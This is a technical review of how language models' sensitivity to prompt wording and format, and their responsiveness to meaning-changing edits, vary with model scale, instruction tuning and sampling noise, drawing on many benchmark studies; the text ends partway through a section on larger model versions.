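# Semantic responsiveness and spurious prompt sensitivity in language models as they scale

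## Two kinds of sensitivity and how each is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text, one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its prompt is everything it receives before it answers, including instructions, worked examples and background. Changing the prompt may change the answer, whether or not there is a good reason for it to change.

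Suppose the prompt is "The town library opens at nine on weekdays. Can Maria borrow a book there at ten this Tuesday? Answer:" The right reply is yes. Changing "Answer:" to "ANSWER:" doesn't change the right reply, so a model that switches to no has reacted to capitalization. Adding "The library is shut all this week for repairs" to the original prompt changes the right reply to no. A model that still replies yes has failed to account for the new information.

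Semantic responsiveness means changing the answer when the input's meaning changes in a way that bears on the answer, as it does with the repairs or would if the user had a different goal. Spurious prompt sensitivity means changing the answer when only format or wording has changed and the meaning relevant to the task has not. An edit that leaves the right answer the same, like the capitals, is a meaning-preserving change. Such changes include synonyms, altered word order, typing errors, stray spaces and capitals, and paraphrases, all of which Liu and Chu (2026) tested in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. Some context is harder to classify than capitals and repairs, and people disagree about whether certain cues, meaning pieces of context that may shift an answer, should do so.

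Much of the argument over these two sensitivities concerns how they change as models grow. Scale here means a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, though the word is often used more broadly. The scaling laws described in *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) relate a model's prediction error to its parameters, training data and computing budget, so a "large" model and a "small" one may differ in several of these at once. Developers also train models further after they have learned to predict text. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to the extra computing spent on these steps. Two models with the same number of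 parameters can therefore differ in whether they have had instruction tuning or reasoning training.

### Invariance tests and directional tests

Testing for both sensitivities together comes from software engineering, where a tester may not know a program's correct output but does know whether and how the output should change when the input does. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language software in a method called CheckList. Its invariance test makes an edit that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. Its directional expectation test makes an edit with a known effect and checks that the prediction moves in the expected direction, or at least does not move the opposite way. Neither test requires labeled answers.

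They tried both kinds of test on programs that judge whether a tweet to an airline is positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another should not change the verdict, and adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive. Google's commercial service failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. Microsoft's failed 7.0% and 0.8%. The gap between the two services was more than twice as large on the negative-phrase tests, so the place-name tests alone would have understated it.

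The negative-phrase test counts a failure only when the positive score rises by more than 0.1, so a program that returns the same score for every tweet passes both this test and the place-name test. CheckList catches such a program with a separate set of simple labeled examples. For the two tests to catch it without those examples, the directional test would have to require the answer to change.

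In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to existing test items that typically changed the correct answer. For example, they changed a true caption about two similar dogs in a picture to say there were three, which made it false. The paper's measure, contrast consistency, gives a model credit only when it is right on every item in a cluster of near-identical ones. Performance was up to 25% lower than on the original tests, although the experts had not designed the edits to make any particular model fail.

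*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies both tests to the same items. It starts with school mathematics problems that a model can already solve without writing out its reasoning. Each problem is then paraphrased, which should not change the answer, and separately edited by changing exactly one number, usually by 1 or 2. A model that works out the edited problem should change its answer, while one that has memorised the original may repeat the old answer.

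### Spread, flip rate and directional response

Three numbers do most of the work in this literature. The spread is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across equivalent prompts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, who found gaps of up to 76 points, write it for formats *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and a set of test items *D* as

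spread = maxᵢ accuracy(*p*ᵢ, *D*) − minᵢ accuracy(*p*ᵢ, *D*).

To keep the formats equivalent, they varied only details such as capitalization, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. Capitalization alone could change accuracy. On one task, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 71.4% when "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" were put in lower case. On another, it rose from 37.2% to 44.1% when "Passage" and "Answer" were put in all capitals. Users therefore have no general rule about capitalization to follow. The spread also depends on how many formats are tested, since adding more can widen it but never narrow it.

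The spread compares totals, so it can miss changes that cancel out. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that some paraphrases turned right answers wrong and others turned wrong answers right. If a new format makes 10 answers in 100 wrong and corrects another 10, accuracy stays the same and the spread is zero, even though 20 users in 100 would have got a different answer.

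The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes when the prompt is changed without altering its meaning. It includes changes that cancel out in the accuracy gap between the two prompts. If a share *a* of items goes from right to wrong and a share *b* from wrong to right, the accuracy gap is |*a* − *b*|, while the flip rate is *a* + *b* plus the share that moves from one wrong answer to another.

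Flip rates from different studies are not always comparable. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about chest X-rays, counts a question as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases changes the answer. That suits a hospital, where even one contradiction is a problem, but it makes the flip rate grow with the number of paraphrases per question. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, a question with four paraphrases would flip 18.5% of the time.

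A flip rate is also only as reliable as the claim that the paraphrases preserve meaning. Sadanandan and Behzadan had one model write the paraphrases and another check them, and the checker rejected 93.3% of those that used negation. A third model agreed with the checker on 458 of 500 pairs. That agreement is decent, but some paraphrases that change the meaning probably remain, and flips on those would be wrongly counted as spurious sensitivity.

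Counting flips misses shifts in probability that leave the model's most likely answer unchanged, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the person's gender. The swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a plain paraphrase did. But changing a biography to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the odds the model gives that answer) by about half a unit.

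The third number, the directional response, is the share of meaning-changing edits that move the answer in the right direction. It varies a good deal with how obvious the edit is. On programming tasks, *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found that most models rewrote their code when "max" became "min" or when a clear numerical limit appeared, but tended to reproduce the familiar solution when the specification changed subtly. A high score on obvious edits is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to subtle ones.

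When an edit should change the answer, a low score can mean that the model kept its original answer or that it switched to a different wrong one. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases by making small edits to logic problems. On one set of deduction problems, accuracy consistently dropped when the edit changed the correct answer. Most of the models showed signs of keeping the original answer, but Qwen may have failed because the reasoning was difficult. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tests another explanation, that a model may treat the changed condition as a typo and answer the question the user seems to have meant. Telling models that the problem was correct as written and that they should follow it literally helped somewhat, but most of the failures remained, so this explanation accounts for some of them at best.

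### A hundred items and three models

A hypothetical test has 100 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer yes. Each comes in an original version, a version with changed capitals, and a version with a new fact that reverses the correct answer. Three models take the test. The first always answers yes, and the second answers by coin toss. The third follows the meaning, though imperfectly. It gets 90 of the originals right. Changing the capitals makes three of those 90 answers wrong and corrects one of the other ten. On 85 questions, it answers the original correctly and switches to the new correct answer when the fact is added.

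| Model | Accuracy on originals | Spread | Flip rate | Directional response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | about 50% | about 6 points | about 50% | about 25% |
| Follows meaning | 90% | 2 points | 4% | 85% |

The model that always replies yes has the best spread and flip rate of the three because its answers never change, but it is useless. The coin also has a small spread. Two batches of 100 tosses usually come out within a few points of each other, even though about half the individual answers change between them.

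The coin scores 25% because half its answers change when the new fact arrives, and half of those changes go from the old correct answer to the new one. The other half go in the opposite direction. Counting every change as responsiveness would give the coin 50%. Studies should state the chance level, since it depends on the scoring rule. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, tests whether a model scores a true caption above an altered, false one, and guessing gets that right half the time.

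Directional response can also mislead when used alone. A model that answers all 100 originals correctly and reverses its answer whenever a single character of the prompt changes would score 100% on directional response. But changing only the capitalization would make every answer wrong, so its flip rate would also be 100% and its spread would be 100 points.

Some real models behave like milder versions of the model that always replies yes. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate, 9.4%, of the three X-ray models they examined closely. When they replaced the X-rays with blank grey images, 85.0% of its answers stayed the same. The smaller MedGemma-4B flipped on 18.2% of questions but kept only 66.4% of its answers with the blank images. Some of the larger model's consistency therefore seems to come from relying on the text of the question and making little use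 of the X-ray.

They read this as a trade-off between stability and use of the evidence. Three models are limited evidence for a trade-off, and the third, CheXagent, fits it badly. It had the highest flip rate, 28.1%, yet kept 71.2% of its answers when the image was removed. The comparison does show that a model can have a low flip rate because it makes little use of the image.

### Repeating the identical prompt

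The coin changed half its answers when someone altered the capitals, but it would have changed half of them even if the prompt had stayed the same. Real models also have some of this randomness. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model should in theory produce the most likely token every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

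In practice, setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but not all of it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes the remaining variation to hardware, where small rounding differences can change one token and therefore the text that follows. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature at all.

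Two outputs can differ in text but give the same answer, so answers change less often than text does. Sending the identical prompt several times shows how often the answers disagree without any change in wording, and this rate can be compared with the disagreement between wordings. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, made this comparison for four models on three sets of questions, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and five answers per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two different wordings disagreed about correctness more often than two repeats of one wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the disagreement rate was 6.6% across repeats and 17.2% across wordings. In the one exception, the model got about 1% of the questions right, which left little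 room for disagreement about correctness. At a temperature of zero, repeats differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases and wordings in up to 16.4%.

A little algebra shows what the comparison measures. If a model has probability *p* of answering an item correctly, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 32% when it is 0.8 and about 2% when it is 0.99. Now let two wordings have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. One run of each will disagree with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). Take away the average disagreement of each wording with itself, and what remains is exactly

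(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The excess over repeats is zero when wording makes no difference, however noisy the model is. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the excess is 10.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about 0.33 in the chance of a correct answer. That is a large effect for a change in wording that should have none. The excess is zero both for the coin (50% minus 50%) and for the model that always replies yes. Neither has spurious prompt sensitivity by the corrected measure, so the directional test is needed to rule them out.

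Many studies run each prompt only once, so they cannot subtract run-to-run variation from their estimates of prompt sensitivity. *Brittlebench* (2026) also runs each prompt once, and therefore treats its estimate as an upper bound. How much this matters depends on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models for ideas and found that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality, while differences between runs of the same model explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and run-to-run differences 34%. If two prompts were compared on the number of ideas with one run each, the difference would mostly reflect run-to-run variation.

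The noise also differs between models, which complicates comparisons across scale. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), small hardware variations have a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on those near 0 or 1. A model that is more certain of its answers will therefore change them less often when the same prompt is repeated, whether or not it understands the prompt better. Yang and colleagues saw this effect in two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answering questions about whether patients could manage at home. Swapping the patient's gender shifted the two models' answers by almost the same amount, but the shift was statistically significant only for the larger model, because its repeats were less than half as noisy.

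Edits meant to change the meaning also change the wording, so their effect has to be compared with that of a paraphrase. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%, a difference that chance could explain, so the result doesn't show sensitivity to gender. The size of the edit also matters. In a separate test on one question, flips rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. A fair comparison therefore uses a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the edit being tested.

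In the medical tests, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 no longer stood out when compared with a paraphrase of matching size. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the stricter paraphrase baseline does not explain the whole drop. Paraphrasing a medical note can also change its meaning slightly, which makes that baseline too strict. The method can still detect effects. When the patient's gender was swapped, the smaller Llama changed 87% of its answers to "Is this patient male?" and the larger one changed 96%, while paraphrases changed almost none.

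That last result shows semantic responsiveness with a blunt edit and a plain question. The dispute is over the cases in between, and it involves two questions. The first is whether spurious prompt sensitivity gives way to semantic responsiveness as models gain parameters. The second is what a predictor, meaning a person or system that forecasts what a model will choose on a given input, must still know about that input if it does. If wording stopped mattering altogether, the facts and goals in the prompt might be enough. Otherwise the predictor needs the exact text, including capitalization.

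## The case that larger models respond more to meaning and less to form

On this view, a small model's answer depends heavily on the exact text of a question, because the model has the capacity for little more than shallow associations, such as one word often following another or praise going with the label "positive". A larger model can combine more of the prompt into a representation of what it asks. Two wordings of the same question then lead to nearly the same representation and the same answer, while a new fact leads to a different answer. If this is right, scale should both lower the flip rate and raise the directional response. Anyone forecasting a model's choice, for instance from a belief inferred from its other answers, could then worry less about the prompt's exact text as models grow.

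### Misleading instructions

Some early evidence pointed the other way. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models of 235 million to 175 billion parameters could tell if one sentence follows from another. They placed each pair of sentences in one of more than 30 templates. Some templates gave a proper instruction, such as asking whether the first sentence justifies saying the second. Others asked something misleading ("is this a sports news?"), inserted an unrelated remark about boiling bonito flakes, or added no text at all. They then trained most of the models on a few labeled examples in the same template. They gave the largest, GPT-3, 16 examples in its prompt instead of extra training.

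The models learned just as fast with the instruction about bonito flakes as with the proper one, whereas a person would do better with the proper one. GPT-3 did about as well with misleading templates as with good ones, and only the templates with no added text clearly hurt its performance. Scaling to 175 billion parameters had therefore not made the meaning of the instruction matter.

There was a hint of a size effect when the models saw no examples. Only the instruction-tuned T0 models did much better than chance in that setting. T0 with 3 billion parameters did no better with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones. With 11 billion, it did better with proper instructions than with irrelevant or wildly misleading ones, but not mildly misleading ones. T0++, which also has 11 billion parameters but was trained on more datasets, did best with proper instructions, and the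 difference was statistically significant in every comparison. But even T0++ scored 78% when the question in the template was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. A model that took that question literally would have scored 52.7%, since every sentence in the test was grammatical.

Webson and Pavlick argue that the models weren't ignoring the instructions altogether, because some categories of template did reliably worse than others. They found that instruction tuning made T0 more accurate and more consistent across prompts. But after training on a few examples, T0 was worse than a model of the same size without instruction tuning at telling proper instructions from bad ones. Webson and Pavlick call such models "too robust", which fits because a user who wants a grammar check would get the wrong task done.

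### Flipped labels and invented labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, changed the examples in the prompt instead of the instruction. In-context learning means picking up a task from solved examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label for tasks such as classifying reviews as positive or negative. In the main experiment, they flipped every label, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", then scored the model's answers against the original labels. A model that relies on what it learned in training should score well above 50%, while one that follows the examples perfectly should score near zero.

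Small models' accuracy fell only slightly and often stayed at or above chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so at least 67.8% of its answers must have moved from the ordinary label to the flipped one. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. PaLM provides the cleanest comparison because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data and procedure. GPT-3 fell only to about chance, even with 175 billion parameters, so the size at which this ability appears must also depend on other things.

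A second experiment replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". The examples still show which reviews get which label, so a model that learns from them should lose little accuracy. Small models lost much more than large ones. On the sentence-pair task that Webson and Pavlick used, PaLM scored around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

Together, these experiments come close to the invariance and directional tests described earlier, since renaming the labels doesn't change the task and flipping them reverses the answer the examples call for. In the same model families, larger models handled both changes better. I give this more weight than any other early result in favor of the view.

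Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at following flipped ones. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, was more accurate than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. But with every example label flipped, its accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance at any size. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens both a model's learning from examples and its reliance on associations it already has, but strengthens the second more. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 complicates this, since it belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models and still followed most of the flipped labels. OpenAI had not published enough about that model's base model to isolate the effect of tuning.

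Later work disagrees about how large a model has to be to override a label's usual meaning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that smaller models struggle to do so even with hundreds of examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on contextual understanding tasks.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) explains the size effect less flatteringly, arguing that small models concentrate on the most important features of the examples, while larger ones cover more features and are more easily distracted by noise. If so, the ability to follow flipped labels also makes larger models more vulnerable to mislabeled data. The flipping experiment can't settle whether this is better described as an ability or a weakness, because that depends on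 whether the user flipped the labels on purpose. The "foo" and "bar" experiment avoids this problem because its labels don't contradict anything.

### Templates from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 on prompts with the same content laid out in plain text, Markdown, JSON or YAML. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with its best layout and 50.0% with its worst. One version of GPT-4 scored 81.3% with its best layout and 77.8% with its worst.

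Each version of GPT-4 had a smaller spread than the standard GPT-3.5 on five of the seven sets of results. One of the exceptions was very large: on HumanEval, a programming test, the version of GPT-4 with the narrow MMLU spread scored 76.2% with plain text and 21.95% with JSON. GPT-3.5's spread on the same test was about 20 points. He and colleagues treat GPT-4 as the larger model, but the two also differ in training that OpenAI has not disclosed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

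They also measured how often a model gave the same answer under two layouts. On MMLU, this consistency was below 0.5 for GPT-3.5 and above 0.5 for GPT-4. Much of that difference follows from accuracy. A model that gets 81.3% of questions right with one layout and 77.8% with another must get at least 59.1% right with both. Two correct answers to a multiple-choice question are the same answer, so GPT-4 could hardly have scored below 0.5. GPT-3.5's lowest score, 16% agreement between Markdown and JSON, is lower than its accuracy would suggest. If its answers under the two layouts were independent, both would be right about 30% of the time, so the score may also count differences in how the model wrote its answers.

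### Interactions among words

Accuracy and consistency register only the final answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes in what produces it. They start from a single score for a multiple-choice question, the log-odds of the correct option:

*v* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct option's letter. They then hide words of the question and its options behind a placeholder, in every possible combination, and record the score each time. This lets them assign part of the score to each set of words *S*:

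*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*R*|) *v*(*R*), summed over every subset *R* of *S*,

where *v*(*R*) is the score when only the words in *R* are visible. They call *I*(*S*) an interaction.

Their example is the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. For these two words, the formula becomes

*I*(green, hand) = *v*(green, hand) − *v*(green) − *v*(hand) + *v*(neither).

Suppose that, for the phrase "green hand", the score for the meaning "beginner" is 0 with neither word visible, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 2.0 with both. Subtracting the words' separate contributions of 0.2 and 0.1 from 2.0 leaves an interaction of 1.7, the part of the score that needs both words. For any number of words, the separate contributions and interactions add up to the full score. The method also includes interactions that any one of several words can trigger, as "terrible"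 or "awful" might in a bad review.

The sum would be exact for any function of the visible words, so its exactness doesn't show that a model computes its answer this way. Keeping only the top 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced the models' scores with very little error, which is better evidence. Qin and colleagues therefore rescale the interactions so that the largest has size 1 and keep those above 0.1, which they call salient.

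To measure sensitivity, they put the same question into two templates that differ only in format. For each interaction that is salient in at least one of them, they compute

|*I*₁ − *I*₂| / ((|*I*₁| + |*I*₂|) / 2),

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are its rescaled values under the two templates. They average this over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which contributes about 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which contributes the maximum of 2.

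They applied the measure to 50 open models, using five templates that varied capitals, colons and the punctuation of the option letters. On ARC, a set of school science questions, scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Lower scores are better, but even 1.268 is high. A model would get that score if every salient interaction grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5.

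Within most series, larger models scored lower:

| Series | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Sensitivity at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 base | 7, 13, 70 | 1.716, 1.628, 1.507 |
| Llama-2 chat | 7, 13, 70 | 1.691, 1.541, 1.433 |
| Qwen2 instruct | 0.5, 1.5, 7, 72 | 1.669, 1.477, 1.368, 1.304 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 1.684, 1.676, 1.606, 1.565, 1.454, 1.430, 1.268 |
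| Qwen3 instruct | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1.668, 1.639, 1.484, 1.499, 1.425, 1.406 |
| OLMo-2 instruct | 1, 7, 13, 32 | 1.739, 1.629, 1.631, 1.623 |
| OLMo base | 1, 7 | 1.632, 1.699 |

The score falls steadily with size in both Llama-2 series, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. OLMo-2 barely changes beyond 7 billion parameters, and the original OLMo gets worse with size, though Qin and colleagues leave that pair out of their size comparison. Size is also a poor guide across families, since Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored lower than OLMo-2 with 32 billion.

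Almost every instruction-tuned model was also less sensitive than its base model. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered sensitivity too, and the first example usually lowered it the most. Models that use all their parameters for every token were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. The main results held on MMLU and with different cutoffs for salience. They also held for paraphrased and reordered instructions on open-ended requests, though those tests mainly used Llama-2.

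However, the result depends on the measure. When Qin and colleagues compared the models' final internal states directly, they found no consistent difference between base and instruction-tuned models. They consider those measures too coarse, and models with lower interaction scores also gave more consistent answers, which supports their view. But other studies find no steady benefit from size. One, cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), covers the same Llama-2 chat series. Another, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), covers questions about images.

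Size also helped least where sensitivity was highest. Qin and colleagues sorted the interactions by how many of the input words they involve. Those involving up to a third of the words were already the most stable and improved the most in larger models, while those involving more than two thirds were the least stable and hardly improved. This fits poorly with the idea that a larger model forms one steady representation of the whole question, which should make the complex interactions steadier too. But some of the instability may come from how the interactions are calculated. Calculating an interaction among ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 separate scores, so small errors can build up.

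A model's answer can also stay the same when much of what produces it changes. In their case studies, changing the format left the answer the same, but 60% to 80% of salient interactions reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Presumably many of these changes cancelled out. That is good enough for a user who only needs the answer, but it gives less reason to expect the same answer in another format.

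### Short word sequences and wider context

Another line of evidence concerns how models predict ordinary text. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* words. An *n*-gram model predicts the next word by counting what followed the last few words in a large collection of text, so it cannot use anything earlier in the passage. If larger models' predictions are less like those of an *n*-gram model, the larger models are probably using more of the context.

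Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training. Early on, the models' predictions mostly tracked how common each word was. Later they tracked how common pairs of words were, then longer sequences of up to five words. By the end of training, the larger models' predictions tracked word frequency and short sequences less closely than the smaller models' did. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports a similar order for individual tokens, with models first learning those that need only a short context.

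Five-word sequences are short, and matching them more closely is not yet responding to meaning. Michaelov and colleagues also found that three simple measures, word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity in meaning to the preceding words, together explained at least half the variation in every model's predictions after the first steps of training. They explained the least variation for the largest models, which suggests that those models use more complex cues, but the study did not identify those cues.

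Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' predictions with people's answers on 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common endings were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top five from a model with 160 million parameters included "new" and "pest". The top five from a model with 2.8 billion parameters instead included "colony" and what look like the beginnings of "wasp" and "hive". As models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, their correlation with statistics of five-word sequences fell from 0.57 to 0.44, and their rankings of the endings generally came closer to people's.

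This seems to conflict with Michaelov and colleagues' finding that five-word statistics mattered more in larger models. Jacobs and Grobol's counting method may explain the difference. They took their counts from Wikipedia, and when a five-word sequence doesn't appear there, their score uses shorter sequences instead. Their five-word score may therefore partly measure the short-sequence statistics that larger models rely on less.

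The evidence on meaning itself is weaker. Jacobs and Grobol tested whether words close in meaning among people's endings were also close among the models'. The overlap rose from 48.7% to 49.8% with 40 times as many parameters, and stricter versions of the test showed no significant gain.

A model that uses more of its context can also be affected by more irrelevant wording. In the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, Liu and Chu found that small models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of a prompt template, while larger models were more sensitive to changes in the first half. A larger model may be better at using a fact from a paragraph far back in the prompt, and also more affected by that paragraph's wording.

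### Does steadiness show understanding?

Most of these studies measure only whether larger models respond less to form. Neither Qin and colleagues nor He and colleagues changed a question so that its right answer changed. Their results would therefore look the same whether a model understood the question better or had only become less sensitive to capitals and colons.

Instruction tuning reduces sensitivity to format without adding parameters, so it can help test whether steadier answers come from a better grasp of meaning. If they do, tuning should also make models more responsive to meaning. The results are mixed. Flan-PaLM learned invented labels better than PaLM, and T0++ distinguished good instructions from bad ones better than T0, which was trained on fewer datasets. But Flan-PaLM was worse than PaLM at following flipped labels, and after a few examples T0 was worse than its untuned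 counterpart at telling good instructions from bad. Lower sensitivity to form therefore doesn't show that a model responds more to meaning.

The label experiments show that larger models respond more to meaning and less to form, but they tested only one kind of task and models from 2023 or earlier. Greater general ability could also produce both improvements without any change in how a model treats wording. A model that answers more questions correctly will give the same answer more often across formats, as GPT-4 did on MMLU, and will also answer more of the edited questions correctly.

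A better test would compare several model sizes from one series, using only questions that every size answers reliably in their original form. Each question would get one edit that changes the format and another, of about the same length, that changes the right answer. If the larger models kept their answers after the first edit and changed them correctly after the second, that would be good evidence for the view. If they only kept their answers more often, the falling scores for Llama-2 and Qwen would show only that the larger models' answers are steadier.

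## The case that sensitivity to wording and format survives scale

People who hold this view accept that larger models answer more questions correctly, but they dispute that the gap between a good wording and a bad one reliably shrinks with scale. A model's average accuracy could rise from 60% to 80% while its spread across prompts stayed at 10 points, and a poor choice of format would then lower accuracy by as much as before. The view is compatible with sensitivity falling in some model series, and Qin and colleagues found several where it did. But its proponents argue that a decrease can't be assumed, so a predictor still needs the exact text of a prompt.

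### FormatSpread

The best-known early evidence comes from FormatSpread, a method that Sclar and colleagues designed to estimate a model's spread without testing every format in full. To define which formats are equivalent, they split a format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" into fields. Each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for text, and a joining string (here "||") stands between fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals, and a wrapper, such as round or square brackets. FormatSpread swaps these parts for common alternatives, except that it keeps each descriptor's wording and changes only its capitalization. Further rules exclude layouts that few people would write, such as a line break after "Input:" but none before "Output:".

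Testing hundreds of formats on a thousand questions each would be expensive, so FormatSpread tests them selectively. It uses half its budget to find the best format and the other half to find the worst. To find the best, it keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy, which is very uncertain at first. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible accuracy for each format based on that estimate and its uncertainty, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's estimate. It soon stops testing poor formats in this search. Testing GPT-3.5 on 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average.

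Across 53 tasks, with only 10 randomly chosen formats each, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The 76-point gap came from Llama-2-13B. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama-2 setting. Spreads remained wide in Llama-2-70B, in prompts with more solved examples, and in the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B.

The choice of format could outweigh a fivefold difference in size. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 led by at least 2 points in one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues could not recommend a format that worked well everywhere, because a format's success with one model was a poor predictor of its success with another.

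These results show that wide spreads existed at 70 billion parameters, but they don't rule out that spreads narrow with size. GPT-3.5's median spread was only 6.4 points even with 320 formats, so it was probably steadier than the open models as a group, although its largest spread was 56 points.

### Larger versions of the same models

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2024) conflicts directly with Qin and colleagues' results on the same Llama-2 chat series. Qin and colleagues' measure fell between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation of performance across equivalent prompts rose from 0.133 to 0.156 over the same range, even as average performance improved. The larger model scored about 9% with its worst prompts and 55% with its best.

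Both results can be right, since one concerns final performance and the other concerns interactions among words when capitals and punctuation change. The rise that Cao and colleagues found is also small, and part of it may occur because scores can't go below zero. Prompts that average 10% have less room to differ than prompts that average 30%, so a weak model can look steady because it does badly with every prompt. But even if the whole rise came from this limit, a 45-point gap at 70 billion parameters would still be a serious problem for anyone who has to pick one prompt.

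*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* compares two model sizes from each of three newer families on questions about details in high-resolution images. It uses 48 formats, which combine four kinds of option label, four marks after the label and three ways of separating the options. It also rotates the order of the options, so a bias toward the first option can't explain the results.

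| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.65% | 81.71% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 78.85% | 81.54% | 2.7 points |
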